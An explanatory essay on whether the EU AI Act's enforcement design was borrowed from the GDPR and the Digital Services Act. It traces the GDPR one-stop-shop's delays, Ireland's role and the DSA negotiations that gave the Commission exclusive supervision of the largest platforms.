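# How experience with the GDPR and the Digital Services Act shaped enforcement of the EU AI Act

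## The three laws and what would count as evidence of borrowing

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. National authorities check most AI systems, while the European Commission, the EU's executive body, alone supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. Before the AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) left cross-border cases to national authorities and became known for slow enforcement. The Digital Services Act (DSA) then put the largest online platforms under the Commission. One explanation of the AI Act's design is that its drafters learned from the GDPR's slow enforcement and copied the DSA's solution.

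### The three laws

The GDPR governs what companies and most public bodies may do with personal data. The European Commission proposed it on 25 January 2012 (*General Data Protection Regulation*, 2012), the European Parliament and Council adopted it on 27 April 2016 (*General Data Protection Regulation*, 2016), and it has applied since May 2018. Independent supervisory authorities in the member states enforce it, and the Commission cannot fine companies under it. Under the one-stop-shop, a company deals with a single authority, the one in the country of its main EU establishment, and the other authorities concerned cooperate with that authority through a joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EUR-Lex, *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*).

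The DSA covers online intermediaries, from internet providers and web hosts to marketplaces, social networks and search engines. European Sources Online's *Digital Services Act* (2022) dates the Commission's proposal to 15 December 2020 and the signature of the law to 19 October 2022. The rules began to apply to the largest services in August 2023 and to most others in February 2024, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025). Article 56 of the DSA puts most providers under the authority of the member state where they have their main establishment. Only the Commission enforces the extra duties of very large online platforms and search engines, which are services it has designated because they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

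The AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems and covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and Parliament and Council signed it on 13 June 2024 (European Sources Online, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024). It applies in stages. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for a European Parliament committee, gives the original timetable: the bans from 2 February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, and most of the rest from 2 August 2026. An amending law of July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), has since changed parts of the Act, including the timetable.

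In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for Parliament, Marcelin (2026) calls the Act's enforcement a hybrid. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the market, supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, a part of the Commission with no separate legal existence, supervises general-purpose models. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2026), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has said plainly that the GDPR's joint board has no role in enforcing the AI Act.

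### How the EU makes a law and who then enforces it

All three laws went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission writes the proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the national governments, then examine and amend it, and it becomes law only if both approve the same text. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, a working party of national experts in the Council goes through the technical points, and the member states' ambassadors to the EU take up the sensitive ones. The Council may then adopt a "general approach", which gives Parliament an idea of the governments' political position. Parliament prepares its own position in committee.

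Much of the bargaining happens in trilogues, informal meetings between negotiators for Parliament, Council and Commission. The EU treaties do not mention them. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 trilogues in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, which produced both the DSA and the AI Act. The negotiators work from a "four-column document", with a column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise wording. Staff handle many of the technical points in separate meetings, and the politicians settle what remains. Parliament and Council must then both formally approve the result.

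This procedure makes it hard to find out why a clause exists. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of the negotiations, and Del Monte quotes an EU court ruling that noted the absence of "detailed and uniform minutes". The columns show which institution wanted a provision and roughly when it changed, but they rarely show the reason.

When a law is enforced nationally, an authority in one member state runs the case, and if the company serves the whole EU, people in the 26 other countries depend on that authority's pace and resources. When the Commission enforces a law, it investigates and decides for the entire Union. De Gregorio and Demková (2025), in *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook*, expect central enforcement to be more consistent across borders and national enforcement to fit local circumstances better. They list delays, bottlenecks and forum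 shopping (companies choosing a convenient home authority) among the problems with the GDPR's one-stop-shop, but they also doubt whether the Commission has the capacity for a growing supervisory load.

The enforcers also differ in independence. The GDPR requires completely independent authorities, whereas the Commission is a political body that also proposes legislation. Graux and colleagues raise concerns about the AI Office's independence for this reason. Legislators could have responded to the GDPR's record without moving cases to the Commission. They could have tightened the procedure for national authorities, as they later did in Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 to try to repair the GDPR itself, or set up an independent EU agency.

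### The claim in three parts

The claim that the AI Act's enforcement grew out of the GDPR and the DSA bundles together three statements, any of which could be true while the others are false:

1. **Central supervision.** The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models because national enforcement of the GDPR had worked badly in cross-border cases.
2. **Systemic risk.** The AI Act took this legal category, which triggers extra duties for some models, from the DSA, where it triggers duties for the largest platforms.
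3. **Codes of practice.** The AI Act took from the DSA the idea of a voluntary document, drawn up with the regulator, that providers may rely on to show that they meet their duties.

Versions of the statement about central supervision date back to at least September 2021, when a contributor to Verfassungsblog (2021), a website on constitutional law, described how one inactive authority can hold up a case for the whole of Europe and wrote of the lesson to draw from the GDPR's enforcement scheme. Zhou (2025), in a Stanford working paper, blames the GDPR's reliance on national authorities for inconsistent application and weak deterrence, and suggests that the AI Office's central role may improve enforcement. This comparison of how the two systems are likely to perform is not evidence of borrowing, because it would hold even if the AI Act's drafters had never considered the GDPR. Zhou also expects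 the GDPR's problems to recur under the AI Act because so much of the Act still depends on national authorities. Even if the statement about central supervision were fully confirmed, it would therefore explain only one part of the law.

The statements about systemic risk and codes of practice describe copying from the DSA, which should make the AI Act resemble it, whereas the statement about central supervision describes a reaction against the GDPR, which should make the AI Act differ from it. The lesson from the GDPR could also have reached the AI Act indirectly, if the DSA's drafters centralised supervision because of the GDPR and the AI Act's drafters then simply followed the DSA.

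### Why resemblance is not enough

Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul De Hert, two law professors in Brussels, called the resemblance between EU technology laws "mimesis" in the European Law Blog's *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis* (2021). They distinguished mimesis in definitions (new legal actors modelled on the GDPR's "controllers" and "processors"), in substance (similar principles and rights) and in institutions (similar supervisory bodies). Their example of institutional mimesis is the European Data Innovation Board, which the Commission had proposed in a law on data sharing. Its name recalls the European Data Protection Board, but bodies with similar names may have quite different powers. The Data Protection Board can take binding decisions, while the innovation board is only a group of experts.

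By contrast, the two authors found no trace of the GDPR's scheme in the DSA. They suggested path dependency as the reason, because the drafters were extending the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 and kept to its aims. That is plausible, but the drafters may instead have studied the GDPR closely and decided to avoid its model.

Two laws can also resemble each other because they share a constraint. The opening recitals (the numbered paragraphs of reasons before a law's articles) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) warn that diverging national laws harm the internal market. The AI Act's opening recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), give the same warning. Both laws rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of that market. A drafter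 who relies on Article 114 has to include a similar warning, whether or not they have consulted the other law.

Other similarities arise because EU institutions draft from common guides. A feature that follows the guides is therefore very weak evidence of its origin, while a departure from them is more informative. Papakonstantinou and De Hert (2022) point out in *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU* that the Commission has kept naming its digital laws "Acts" although the EU's drafting guide discourages short titles of this kind. The naming looks deliberate, but because it is shared by a series of laws, it doesn't show which of them, if any, was the model.

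### Four kinds of evidence

Better evidence of deliberate borrowing would come from drafters' stated reasons, copied text or thresholds, the order of events and the people involved, and the lack of a more plausible source.

Stated reasons are the most direct evidence of borrowing. They appear in the explanatory memorandum and impact assessment that accompany a Commission proposal, in the recitals, and in speeches and negotiating documents. The 2026 amendment contains a clear example. Recital 32 gives the Commission powers over AI systems embedded in very large platforms, "considering the existing supervisory and enforcement system" under the DSA. Here the legislators name the older law and say how it bears on the new rule. But a 2026 recital about AI systems inside platforms cannot show what negotiators had in mind about general-purpose models in 2023. The timing of any stated reason matters,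 because officials may describe a compromise as a lesson learned only after it has become law. The absence of a stated reason proves even less, because little of a trilogue is written down.

Copied text is easier to check because researchers can compare successive drafts, as the Institute of European Media Law's *DSA synopsis* (2022) does for the DSA, to see when a phrase first appears. A match is stronger evidence of borrowing when the shared wording is unusual. EU laws routinely call for penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so finding those words in two laws is little evidence that one borrowed from the other. A threshold of exactly 45 million users in a chapter on AI models would be very hard to explain without the DSA. "Systemic risk" falls between these cases because the DSA and the AI Act share the term but define it differently.

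The order of events works mostly as a filter: it can rule borrowing out, but it can hardly establish it. The Commission published its first evaluation of the GDPR in June 2020, before it proposed either of the later laws. The DSA and the AI Act then overlapped:

| Step | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 15 December 2020 | 21 April 2021 |
| Council's negotiating position | 25 November 2021 | 6 December 2022 |
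| Parliament's negotiating position | 20 January 2022 | 14 June 2023 |
| Trilogue agreement | 23 April 2022 | 9 December 2023 |
| Signature | 19 October 2022 | 13 June 2024 |

When each feature of the AI Act first appeared matters a good deal, because it determines which version of the DSA the feature could have drawn on. For anything in the AI Act proposal of April 2021, that was a draft only four months old. A feature added in 2023 could have come from the finished law, which the Commission was then starting to use. Ideas could also have travelled through shared personnel. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, spoke for it at the launch of both proposals. Her role shows that there was an opportunity to borrow, but a motive would need separate proof.

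Parts of the AI Act may have come from sources other than the GDPR and the DSA. Graux and colleagues trace much of the Act to EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer that follows an agreed technical standard is presumed to comply. The idea of a code of practice could come from there or from the GDPR, which has its own codes of conduct. The Commission's powers may come from competition law. In its questions and answers on the DSA, the Commission likens its enforcement powers under the DSA to those it has in antitrust cases. If the AI Act contains the same powers, both laws may have drawn them from competition law, rather than the AI Act borrowing them from the DSA. For "systemic risk", the main alternative source is research on frontier AI safety, which studies the dangers of the most capable models.

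This kind of elimination depends on how complete the list of candidate sources is, and it works best on details that only one source explains. More than one source can also contribute to the same law. For example, a legislator could take the reason for central supervision from the GDPR's record and the powers themselves from competition law.

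## How the GDPR's one-stop-shop works and where it failed

Under the one-stop-shop, a company deals with a single authority, called its lead authority. The *DPC statistical report on OSS cross-border complaints* (2022) calls it the company's "sole interlocutor". The report was published by the Data Protection Commission, Ireland's national authority, which has no connection with the European Commission. Most criticism of GDPR enforcement concerns the Irish authority's handling of large technology companies.

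### A complaint from start to finish

Suppose someone in Vienna complains to the Austrian authority about how WhatsApp handles personal data. The Austrian authority must first identify the lead authority. Under Article 56 of the GDPR, that is the authority of the country where the company has its main establishment, normally its central administration in the EU. WhatsApp's is in Dublin, so the Irish authority leads. The Austrian authority takes part as a "concerned" authority and remains the complainant's point of contact. It could keep the case only if the matter were confined to Austria and the Irish authority chose not to take it over.

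The Irish authority then investigates. Article 60 obliges it to send the concerned authorities a draft decision "without delay" but sets no deadline. They then have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If none of them objects, the draft binds them all; otherwise, the lead authority can revise it. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes one such case, in which Microsoft had deleted a suspended user's files after the user asked for a copy of their data. One authority objected to the Irish draft, and it and the Irish authority agreed on a revised version that all the others accepted.

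If the lead authority rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board under Article 65. The Board, on which the national authorities sit, has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in complex cases. After that, a simple majority is enough. Its decision binds the lead authority, which then has one month to issue the final decision to the company.

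In exceptional, urgent cases, Article 66 lets a concerned authority bypass the usual procedure and impose measures in its own country for up to three months. It can also ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. Authorities have had mixed results with this. In 2021 Hamburg's authority temporarily barred Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, but the Board did not find the matter urgent enough for final measures. In 2023 the authority of Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, temporarily banned Facebook's parent company Meta from targeting advertisements by tracking users without their consent. This time the Board ordered the Irish authority to impose a ban across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

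The GDPR sets deadlines for raising objections, for the Board's ruling and for the final decision. It sets none for the investigation, or for the lead authority to revise its draft or refer the dispute to the Board after an objection.

### Why the cases went to Ireland and Luxembourg

Article 56 ties the lead authority to a company's address, so a few countries received most of the important cases. *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (Ryan and Toner, 2021), a report for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), lists Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter among the companies for which Ireland leads. Luxembourg leads for Amazon and PayPal. Between May 2018 and May 2021, 21% of all complaints that authorities passed to one another went to Ireland.

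Security Watchdog, a British screening company, attributes the technology companies' presence in Ireland to favourable tax conditions. Google and Facebook had settled in Dublin before the European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, so the one-stop-shop can hardly have influenced their choice. Under Article 56, that choice later made Ireland's data protection authority their lead regulator across Europe.

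### The WhatsApp case

One Irish inquiry went through nearly all of these stages. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), users and non-users of WhatsApp had complained to the Irish authority about the company's use of their data. The authority opened a general inquiry on its own initiative into whether WhatsApp gave people the information the GDPR requires.

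| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Irish authority opens the inquiry | December 2018 | |
| Draft decision goes to the other authorities | December 2020 | 2 years |
| Irish authority refers the dispute to the Board | 3 June 2021 | More than 5 months |
| Board adopts its binding decision | 28 July 2021 | 8 weeks |
| Irish authority announces the fine | 2 September 2021 | 5 weeks |
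| EU General Court dismisses WhatsApp's action against the Board | 7 December 2022 | 15 months |
| Court of Justice sets that ruling aside | 10 February 2026 | 38 months |

Ireland's Data Protection Commission first proposed fining WhatsApp €50 million (The Journal, *'Patent ambiguity': WhatsApp's record €225 million fine underlines grave transparency issues*, 2021). Eight other authorities objected, and the Irish authority could not reach agreement with them (Data Protection Commission, 2021). The European Data Protection Board then told it to reassess and increase the fine, saying among other things that the amount should take into account the turnover of Facebook, WhatsApp's owner (Agence Europe, *Irish Data Protection Commission fines WhatsApp 225 million euros*). In the end, the Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million, reprimanded it and ordered it to change its practices.

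The Board's part in this went well. It took eight weeks and led to a much heavier penalty. But the Board could not begin until the Irish authority had written a draft, which took two years. The whole process, from the opening of the inquiry to the fine, took two and three-quarter years.

The litigation has lasted longer than the inquiry. The General Court held that WhatsApp could contest only the final Irish decision, in an Irish court. The Court of Justice disagreed because the Board's decision had left the Irish authority no discretion over the points it settled. It sent the case back to the General Court for a ruling on the merits. WhatsApp welcomed the judgment and called the Board an "unelected authority", as quoted in The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). More than seven years after the inquiry opened, the EU courts had decided that WhatsApp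 could sue the Board but had not yet considered whether WhatsApp broke the law.

### Counting the unresolved cases

The best-known statistic about GDPR enforcement is that Ireland had left 98% of its major cases unresolved. Ryan and Toner calculated it from figures for May 2021, when Ireland was the lead authority in 164 cross-border cases and had produced draft decisions in four. They took the number of cases from an overview by the Board and obtained the number of drafts from the authorities' shared database through freedom of information requests. They counted every case without a draft decision as unresolved, which may include cases in which the complainant had already settled with the company. By the same measure, six other important lead authorities had delivered drafts in 9% to 52% of their cases.

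The number of cases is uncertain. Ryan (2021) had counted 196 in *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC's Failure*, a March 2021 submission to the Irish parliament, again with only four decisions. The European Commission's *Comments of the Commission on a request for information*, a 2022 reply to the European Ombudsman after a complaint by ICCL, explains why such counts vary. One entry in the database can stand for several complaints, some entries record only informal exchanges between authorities, and a single decision can close many complaints at once. These are good reasons to distrust the 98%, but the authority responsible for Google, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft still produced only four draft decisions in three years.

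ICCL's *5 years* (2023) found that 63% of the 160 enforcement measures that authorities had taken in EU-level cases by late 2022 were merely reprimands. It also found that the Board had overruled 67% of the Irish authority's inquiry decisions in such cases. The first version of the report, ICCL's *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), had put that share at 75%, and the figure changed because one decision had been missing from the Board's register. The 67% figure is consistent with six decisions out of nine, so it rests on very few cases. Still, the Board had overruled only one other country's authority in this way, and only once.

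The European Commission was less critical. Ryan and Toner had urged it to take member states to court for jeopardising data protection. In its 2022 reply, the Commission said it would act if it concluded that a state was failing in its obligations, and pointed to a "positive trend" in 2021. It agreed with ICCL that enforcement by the Irish authority was "essential", and recalled that it had called on national authorities to step up enforcement in its first review of the GDPR, in June 2020. For its second review, it commissioned research from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which interviewed representatives of authorities in all 27 member states in 2022 and 2023. FRA reported that a lack of resources was undermining enforcement and that many authorities struggled to regulate new technologies.

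### Four separate faults

Critics of the one-stop-shop tend to treat four faults as one: cases are concentrated in one state, resources are scarce, national procedures differ, and the means of forcing a slow authority to act are weak. These faults need to be considered separately because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Cases were concentrated by company as well as by country. Ten companies accounted for 87% of the complaints that the Irish authority led up to September 2023 (Data Protection Commission, *One-Stop-Shop Cross-Border Complaints Statistics Report to September 2023*, 2023). Concentration is not necessarily bad, since an authority that deals with the same companies repeatedly ought to get to know them well. The DSA's central enforcement for the largest platforms concentrates cases even further. The weakness of the Irish arrangement is that the whole EU relies on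 an authority that one country funds and whose decisions that country's courts review.

According to Ryan and Toner, the combined budgets of the EU's data protection authorities grew from €162 million in 2016 to €294.6 million in 2021, but funding did not match caseloads. Germany's authorities had €94.7 million in 2021, while Ireland's, which oversaw most of the largest technology companies, had €19.1 million. Technology specialists were scarce across the EU, making up only 293 of the authorities' 3,014 staff, and 15 member states had four or fewer.

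Funding alone does not explain Ireland's record. Spain's authority, with a budget of €15.8 million, produced 41 draft decisions to Ireland's four. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Spain was not investigating the business models of Google and Facebook, which takes longer. But in *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023), ICCL no longer regarded funding as the main problem.

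The GDPR leaves much of its procedure to national law, so authorities differed over which complaints to admit, what rights the parties had and how to run an investigation. *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, names these differences as a reason the one-stop-shop worked badly. They may also help explain why delay was not confined to Ireland. According to *5 years of the GDPR*, an article from the digital rights network EDRi, the Austrian privacy group noyb reported that 85.9% of more than 800 cases it had brought were undecided and that over 58% had been waiting for more than 18 months. Noyb saw enforcement problems in practically every member state.

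The order of the procedure makes it hard to compel a lead authority to act. Other authorities can object only to a draft decision, and the Board can settle a dispute only after an objection, so neither can step in if the lead authority never finishes its draft. In January 2025 the General Court widened the Board's powers somewhat. The Board had told the Irish authority to carry out new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data, and the Irish authority sued, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers, and lost. The Board can now order a wider investigation, but still only after a draft exists.

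The other routes are hard to use. Article 66 requires exceptional urgency, which is difficult to show when a practice has gone on for years. A complainant can sue an inactive authority, but only in that authority's country. noyb sued in Dublin in 2023, alleging that the Irish authority had failed to investigate parts of three complaints against Meta's services. It withdrew the case in January 2025 and agreed to contribute to the authority's costs.

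### The Irish authority's defence

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) answers its critics with statistics that count complaints rather than cases. *DPC publishes statistical report on handling of cross-border complaints* reports that the DPC had concluded 634 complaints by the end of 2021, about two-thirds of those it had handled as lead authority. By September 2023 that share had reached 79%, while lead authorities elsewhere had concluded only 48% of the complaints Ireland had passed to them. *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 annual report* (2025) puts the DPC's share at 82% by the end of 2024.

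These figures are compatible with ICCL's. By September 2023, 83% of concluded complaints had ended in what the authority calls amicable resolution. A settlement may give complainants what they wanted, such as a copy of their data or its deletion, but it does not establish whether the company treats everyone else lawfully. Establishing that requires an inquiry, and 26% of open complaints were waiting for one to finish.

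The authority can also point to the €4.04 billion in fines it imposed between May 2018 and the end of 2025, nearly all of it imposed from the 2021 WhatsApp decision onwards. In 2025 it imposed €530.8 million, most of it on TikTok for sending users' data to China. MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* gives the total for national authorities across Europe that year, so Ireland accounted for nearly half. It did this with 295 staff and €29.12 million in funding. The Board was partly responsible for the authority's total, because it had raised the WhatsApp fine over Irish resistance, but the total still clearly shows that the authority is willing to punish large companies.

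Others have defended the system as a whole. In *Application of the GDPR successful, but sufficient resources are necessary* (2023), the European Data Protection Board judged the GDPR's first five and a half years a success and considered it too early to revise the law. The Board consists largely of the authorities whose work it was assessing. The European Commission made a stronger point in its 2022 reply, when it compared complex cases against large technology companies to competition investigations, many of which it runs itself and which also take months or years. If the comparison is right, some of the delay comes from the complexity of the cases and would occur under any enforcer.

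The length of the largest inquiries is harder to defend. On 21 September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data between May 2018 and February 2020. It had opened the inquiry in February 2020, more than six years earlier.

The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that companies have paid barely €20 million of about €4.5 billion in fines. Under Irish law, a court must confirm a fine before the company has to pay it, and companies can appeal first. LinkedIn appealed against a €310 million fine in November 2024. A year later, the High Court was still hearing argument about what kind of appeal the law allowed and whether LinkedIn could bring new evidence. In TikTok's case, the court also suspended the order to stop the data transfers, so they could continue until it decided the appeal. A quicker authority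 would have reached the courts sooner but faced the same obstacles there.

### What the 2025 regulation repairs

Parliament and Council have tried to fix the procedure with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which applies from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, 2025). It covers both complaints and inquiries that authorities open on their own initiative (Matheson, *GDPR Procedural Regulation*), but only those that begin after that date.

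The regulation deals most directly with differing national procedures. *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (Pingen, 2026) describes common criteria for admitting a complaint. The regulation also gives the parties clearer rights and sets rules for resolving simple complaints early. Authorities will share an electronic case file, which the European Parliament had pushed for (European Parliament, *Further specifying procedural rules*). Other authorities should therefore be able to follow the lead authority's work long before it presents a finished draft.

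It also limits how long an investigation can take. The deal that Parliament and Council reached in June 2025 gives the lead authority 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The Irish authority took two years to produce its draft in the WhatsApp case, which would have fit within the extended limit, but the Google inquiry took six and a half years and would not have. It is less clear what happens when an authority misses the deadline, and there will be no practice to judge by until well after April 2027.

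ISW Legal's *New rules to streamline cross-border 'one-stop-shop' enforcement* (2025) describes the new regulation as tightening cooperation without reopening the substance of the GDPR. Cases remain concentrated because the lead authority is still the one in the country where a company has its main establishment. National governments still decide how much money their authorities get, and companies can still spend years in the Irish courts before they pay.

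The European Commission had proposed this regulation in July 2023, while Parliament and Council were negotiating the AI Act, which has no one-stop-shop. The Commission was about to start enforcing the DSA against the largest platforms, but it chose to leave GDPR cases with the national authorities and give them better rules.

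## How the DSA gave the Commission supervision of the largest platforms

The Commission's DSA proposal of 15 December 2020 left supervision of the largest platforms to the authorities of their home countries, much as the GDPR does, and let the Commission step in if those authorities failed to act. The Council gave the Commission exclusive power over these platforms in its negotiating position of November 2021.

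### The Commission's first draft

Under the draft, each member state would appoint a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority responsible for the law, and a company would answer to the coordinator in the country of its main establishment. According to recital 72 of the proposal, reproduced in a Council note of 1 June 2021, oversight "should in principle be attributed to the Member States". The coordinators would meet in a European Board for Digital Services, which could advise them but, unlike the European Data Protection Board, could not issue binding decisions.

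The Commission described its role in written replies to the member states, which the Council circulated on 25 May 2021. For example, if the French coordinator suspected that a very large platform based in Ireland was breaking the rules, it could ask the Irish coordinator to act. The Irish coordinator had up to two months to answer. If the answer was unsatisfactory or never came, the French coordinator could refer the matter to the Commission, which had three months to assess it and could then ask the Irish coordinator for specific measures. The Commission could open a case itself only if the Irish coordinator took none.

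Another route applied to the special duties of very large platforms, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks". The home coordinator would first find an infringement and then supervise the platform's efforts to fix it. If those efforts failed, the Commission could open proceedings. A home coordinator could also voluntarily hand over a case to the Commission.

Some observers inferred from the design of the rules that even this limited role was a response to experience with the GDPR. *Platform Oversight in the DSA Draft* (2021), a policy brief from the Berlin think tank SNV, said the draft "seems intent on learning from issues with GDPR enforcement". The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Gearing up for the Digital Decade* likewise concluded that the legislator wanted to avoid the GDPR's mistakes by combining several ways of enforcing the law.

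The Commission gave other reasons when Ireland asked it to justify its involvement. It cited the scale and complexity of possible infringements, the need for expertise at EU level and the harm a very large platform could do in many countries at once. It still called the national coordinators the "primary enforcers" of the DSA, even for these platforms. Its impact assessment of December 2020 had described home-country supervision as "the optimum model for ensuring that rules can effectively be enforced". The Commission wrote that passage after its first evaluation of the GDPR, and Ireland and its allies later quoted it in their arguments against the Commission. If the Commission had learned something from the GDPR by then, it was that home-country supervision needed a backstop rather than a replacement.

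When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the DSA model was therefore a system led by national authorities.

### Who wanted more central supervision

France pushed hardest for a change, but at first it wanted to give more power to the "countries of destination", where a platform's users live, rather than to the Commission. In February 2021 its digital minister, Cédric O, was lobbying senior EU officials to let countries other than the home country fine technology companies over illegal content, according to an AppleInsider report citing the Financial Times.

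By May, France was also suggesting in written questions that central supervision by the Commission from the outset might suit very large platforms better, because going through the home authority would usually lengthen the procedure. It also asked why the DSA offered no arbitration between coordinators who disagreed, treating the GDPR as a model on this point because the European Data Protection Board provides such arbitration.

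Germany warned that the authorities of a single home country might be "overwhelmed" by monitoring companies for the whole EU, and it wanted a shorter procedure for referring cases to the Commission. Slovenia asked whether a coordinator would be impartial where "the country of origin's economic interests are very strong". Neither government named Ireland, but critics had accused the Irish data protection authority of similar failings.

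People outside the Council's working party were blunter. According to Ó Fathaigh's *The Digital Services Act proposal and Ireland*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned the Irish government that the Commission's proposal "will not survive the trilogue process" unless other member states changed their view of the Irish data protection authority. The Irish Times quoted a critic who called GDPR enforcement "particularly poor in Ireland" and said this gave Google and Facebook an advantage over companies elsewhere. The newspaper took the remark as a sign of feeling in the European Parliament.

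### Ireland and its allies

Ireland organised the resistance. *Ireland draws a red line on country of origin principle in DSA* (Bertuzzi, 2021) reports, citing a diplomatic source, that Ireland regarded any erosion of the home-country rule as "a red line". In September 2021 Ireland circulated a joint paper with nine other governments. Successive versions of the paper in a document list from Reset Tech show that Romania and then Malta joined them, making twelve states, nearly half the Council's members.

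The Council of the EU's *Effective supervision under the Digital Services Act* (2021) presented a choice between making a company answer to the country where it is established and making it answer to all 27 member states. The paper argued that the second system would raise costs and create legal uncertainty, and that only the biggest companies could afford to grow under it. This is a strong argument against supervision by every country where a company offers its services, but it has little force against a single European supervisor, which the paper did not consider.

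Ireland's position was more mixed than the phrase "red line" suggests. Before the Commission published its proposal, the Irish government had said that a suitable system would have "at its head a European oversight entity" and that no member state should carry a disproportionate burden. It worried about how the home-country rule would affect relations between member states and their regulators. Ó Fathaigh thinks criticism of the Irish data protection authority influenced this position. In a later meeting with TikTok, the government said it expected the new coordinator's work to "prove exacting for Ireland" because so many companies had their headquarters there. Ireland therefore had something to gain from the Commission taking on the hardest cases.

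### How the power became exclusive

Slovenia chaired the Council in the second half of 2021. On 11 October it sent the other governments the Council of the EU's *Explanation of the third compromise text* (2021), which contains the clearest official comparison between the DSA and the GDPR. The note describes direct enforcement at European level as the DSA proposal's "distinctive feature compared to other systems such as GDPR". It also likens the approach to the EU's banking union, in which the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks, and repeatedly mentions the need to avoid "deadlocks".

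Yet Slovenia was still defending a system in which a platform's home country had primary responsibility for supervising it. Slovenia's text gave the Commission more ways to intervene, for instance when the board of coordinators warned of serious harm, but kept the Commission as an "enforcer of last resort". Six weeks later the Council expanded the Commission's role much further.

| Text | Special duties of very large services | Their other duties |
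|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, December 2020 | Home authority first; Commission if the remedy fails | Home authority first; Commission on request or after inaction |
| Slovenian text, October 2021 | Home authority first; Commission if it fails to investigate | Home authority first; Commission after a dispute or in case of serious harm |
| Council position, November 2021 | Commission alone | Commission, or home authority if the Commission has not opened a case |
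| Final Article 56, October 2022 | Commission alone | Commission, or home authority if the Commission has not opened a case |

According to Buri and van Hoboken (2021), in *The General Approach of the Council on the Digital Services Act*, a group of countries led by France began to support exclusive powers for the Commission around the summit of national leaders on 21 and 22 October. Slovenia circulated another draft of the enforcement rules on 3 November, and ministers approved the Council's position on 25 November.

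The compromise took supervision of the largest platforms away from those platforms' home authorities, as France and its partners wanted. The Irish-led group kept the home-country rule for everyone else and avoided supervision by 27 authorities. Luxembourg had signed the Irish paper, but it welcomed the new arrangement in a statement collected in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It cited the platforms' "pan-European nature" and the parallel with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a fair-competition law then under negotiation, which the Commission alone would enforce against the biggest digital companies. Germany also welcomed the change, which it expected to "ensure effective enforcement". Poland and Hungary supported the text but wanted more say for the countries of destination.

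None of the eight governments that made statements mentioned the GDPR. Buri and van Hoboken nevertheless judged that the whole approach to very large platforms "appears informed by" the GDPR's record and by the "stalemate" at the Irish authority. The documents support this explanation better for the Commission's power to intervene than for its exclusive powers. The Council's chair contrasted the power to intervene with the GDPR, and the governments' worries about delay and overload closely fit that contrast. The recorded reasons for exclusivity are the reach of the platforms and consistency with the DMA, and the bargaining over the home-country rule would have pushed the Council towards it anyway. Politeness may partly explain why the governments didn't mention the GDPR, since a government that hopes for Irish support has good reason not to criticise an Irish authority in writing.

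In the trilogues of early 2022, the negotiators kept the Council's division of powers, which became Article 56. *Better Oversee Big Tech and Enforce Platforms Laws in the EU*, a June 2022 study for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, cited Parliament's criticism of GDPR enforcement to argue that the design of the enforcing institutions was crucial. The study came out after the negotiators had reached their deal, so it cannot have shaped it.

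### From designation to a fine

The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. Under Article 33, the Commission must adjust the number to keep it at a tenth if the population changes by 5% or more from its 2020 level. Platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months. The Commission can use those figures or other information, so a company cannot avoid designation by failing to report. The Commission consults the company's home country before adopting a designation decision. The special duties apply four months after it notifies the company. It ends the designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year. By spring 2025, 25 platforms and two search engines were designated, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight spring 2025* (2025).

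The Commission can request information from a company or require it by binding decision. It can interview people who consent and inspect premises, where its officials may copy records and demand explanations of how algorithms work. It can also order access to databases and algorithms. It can use these powers without first opening a formal case.

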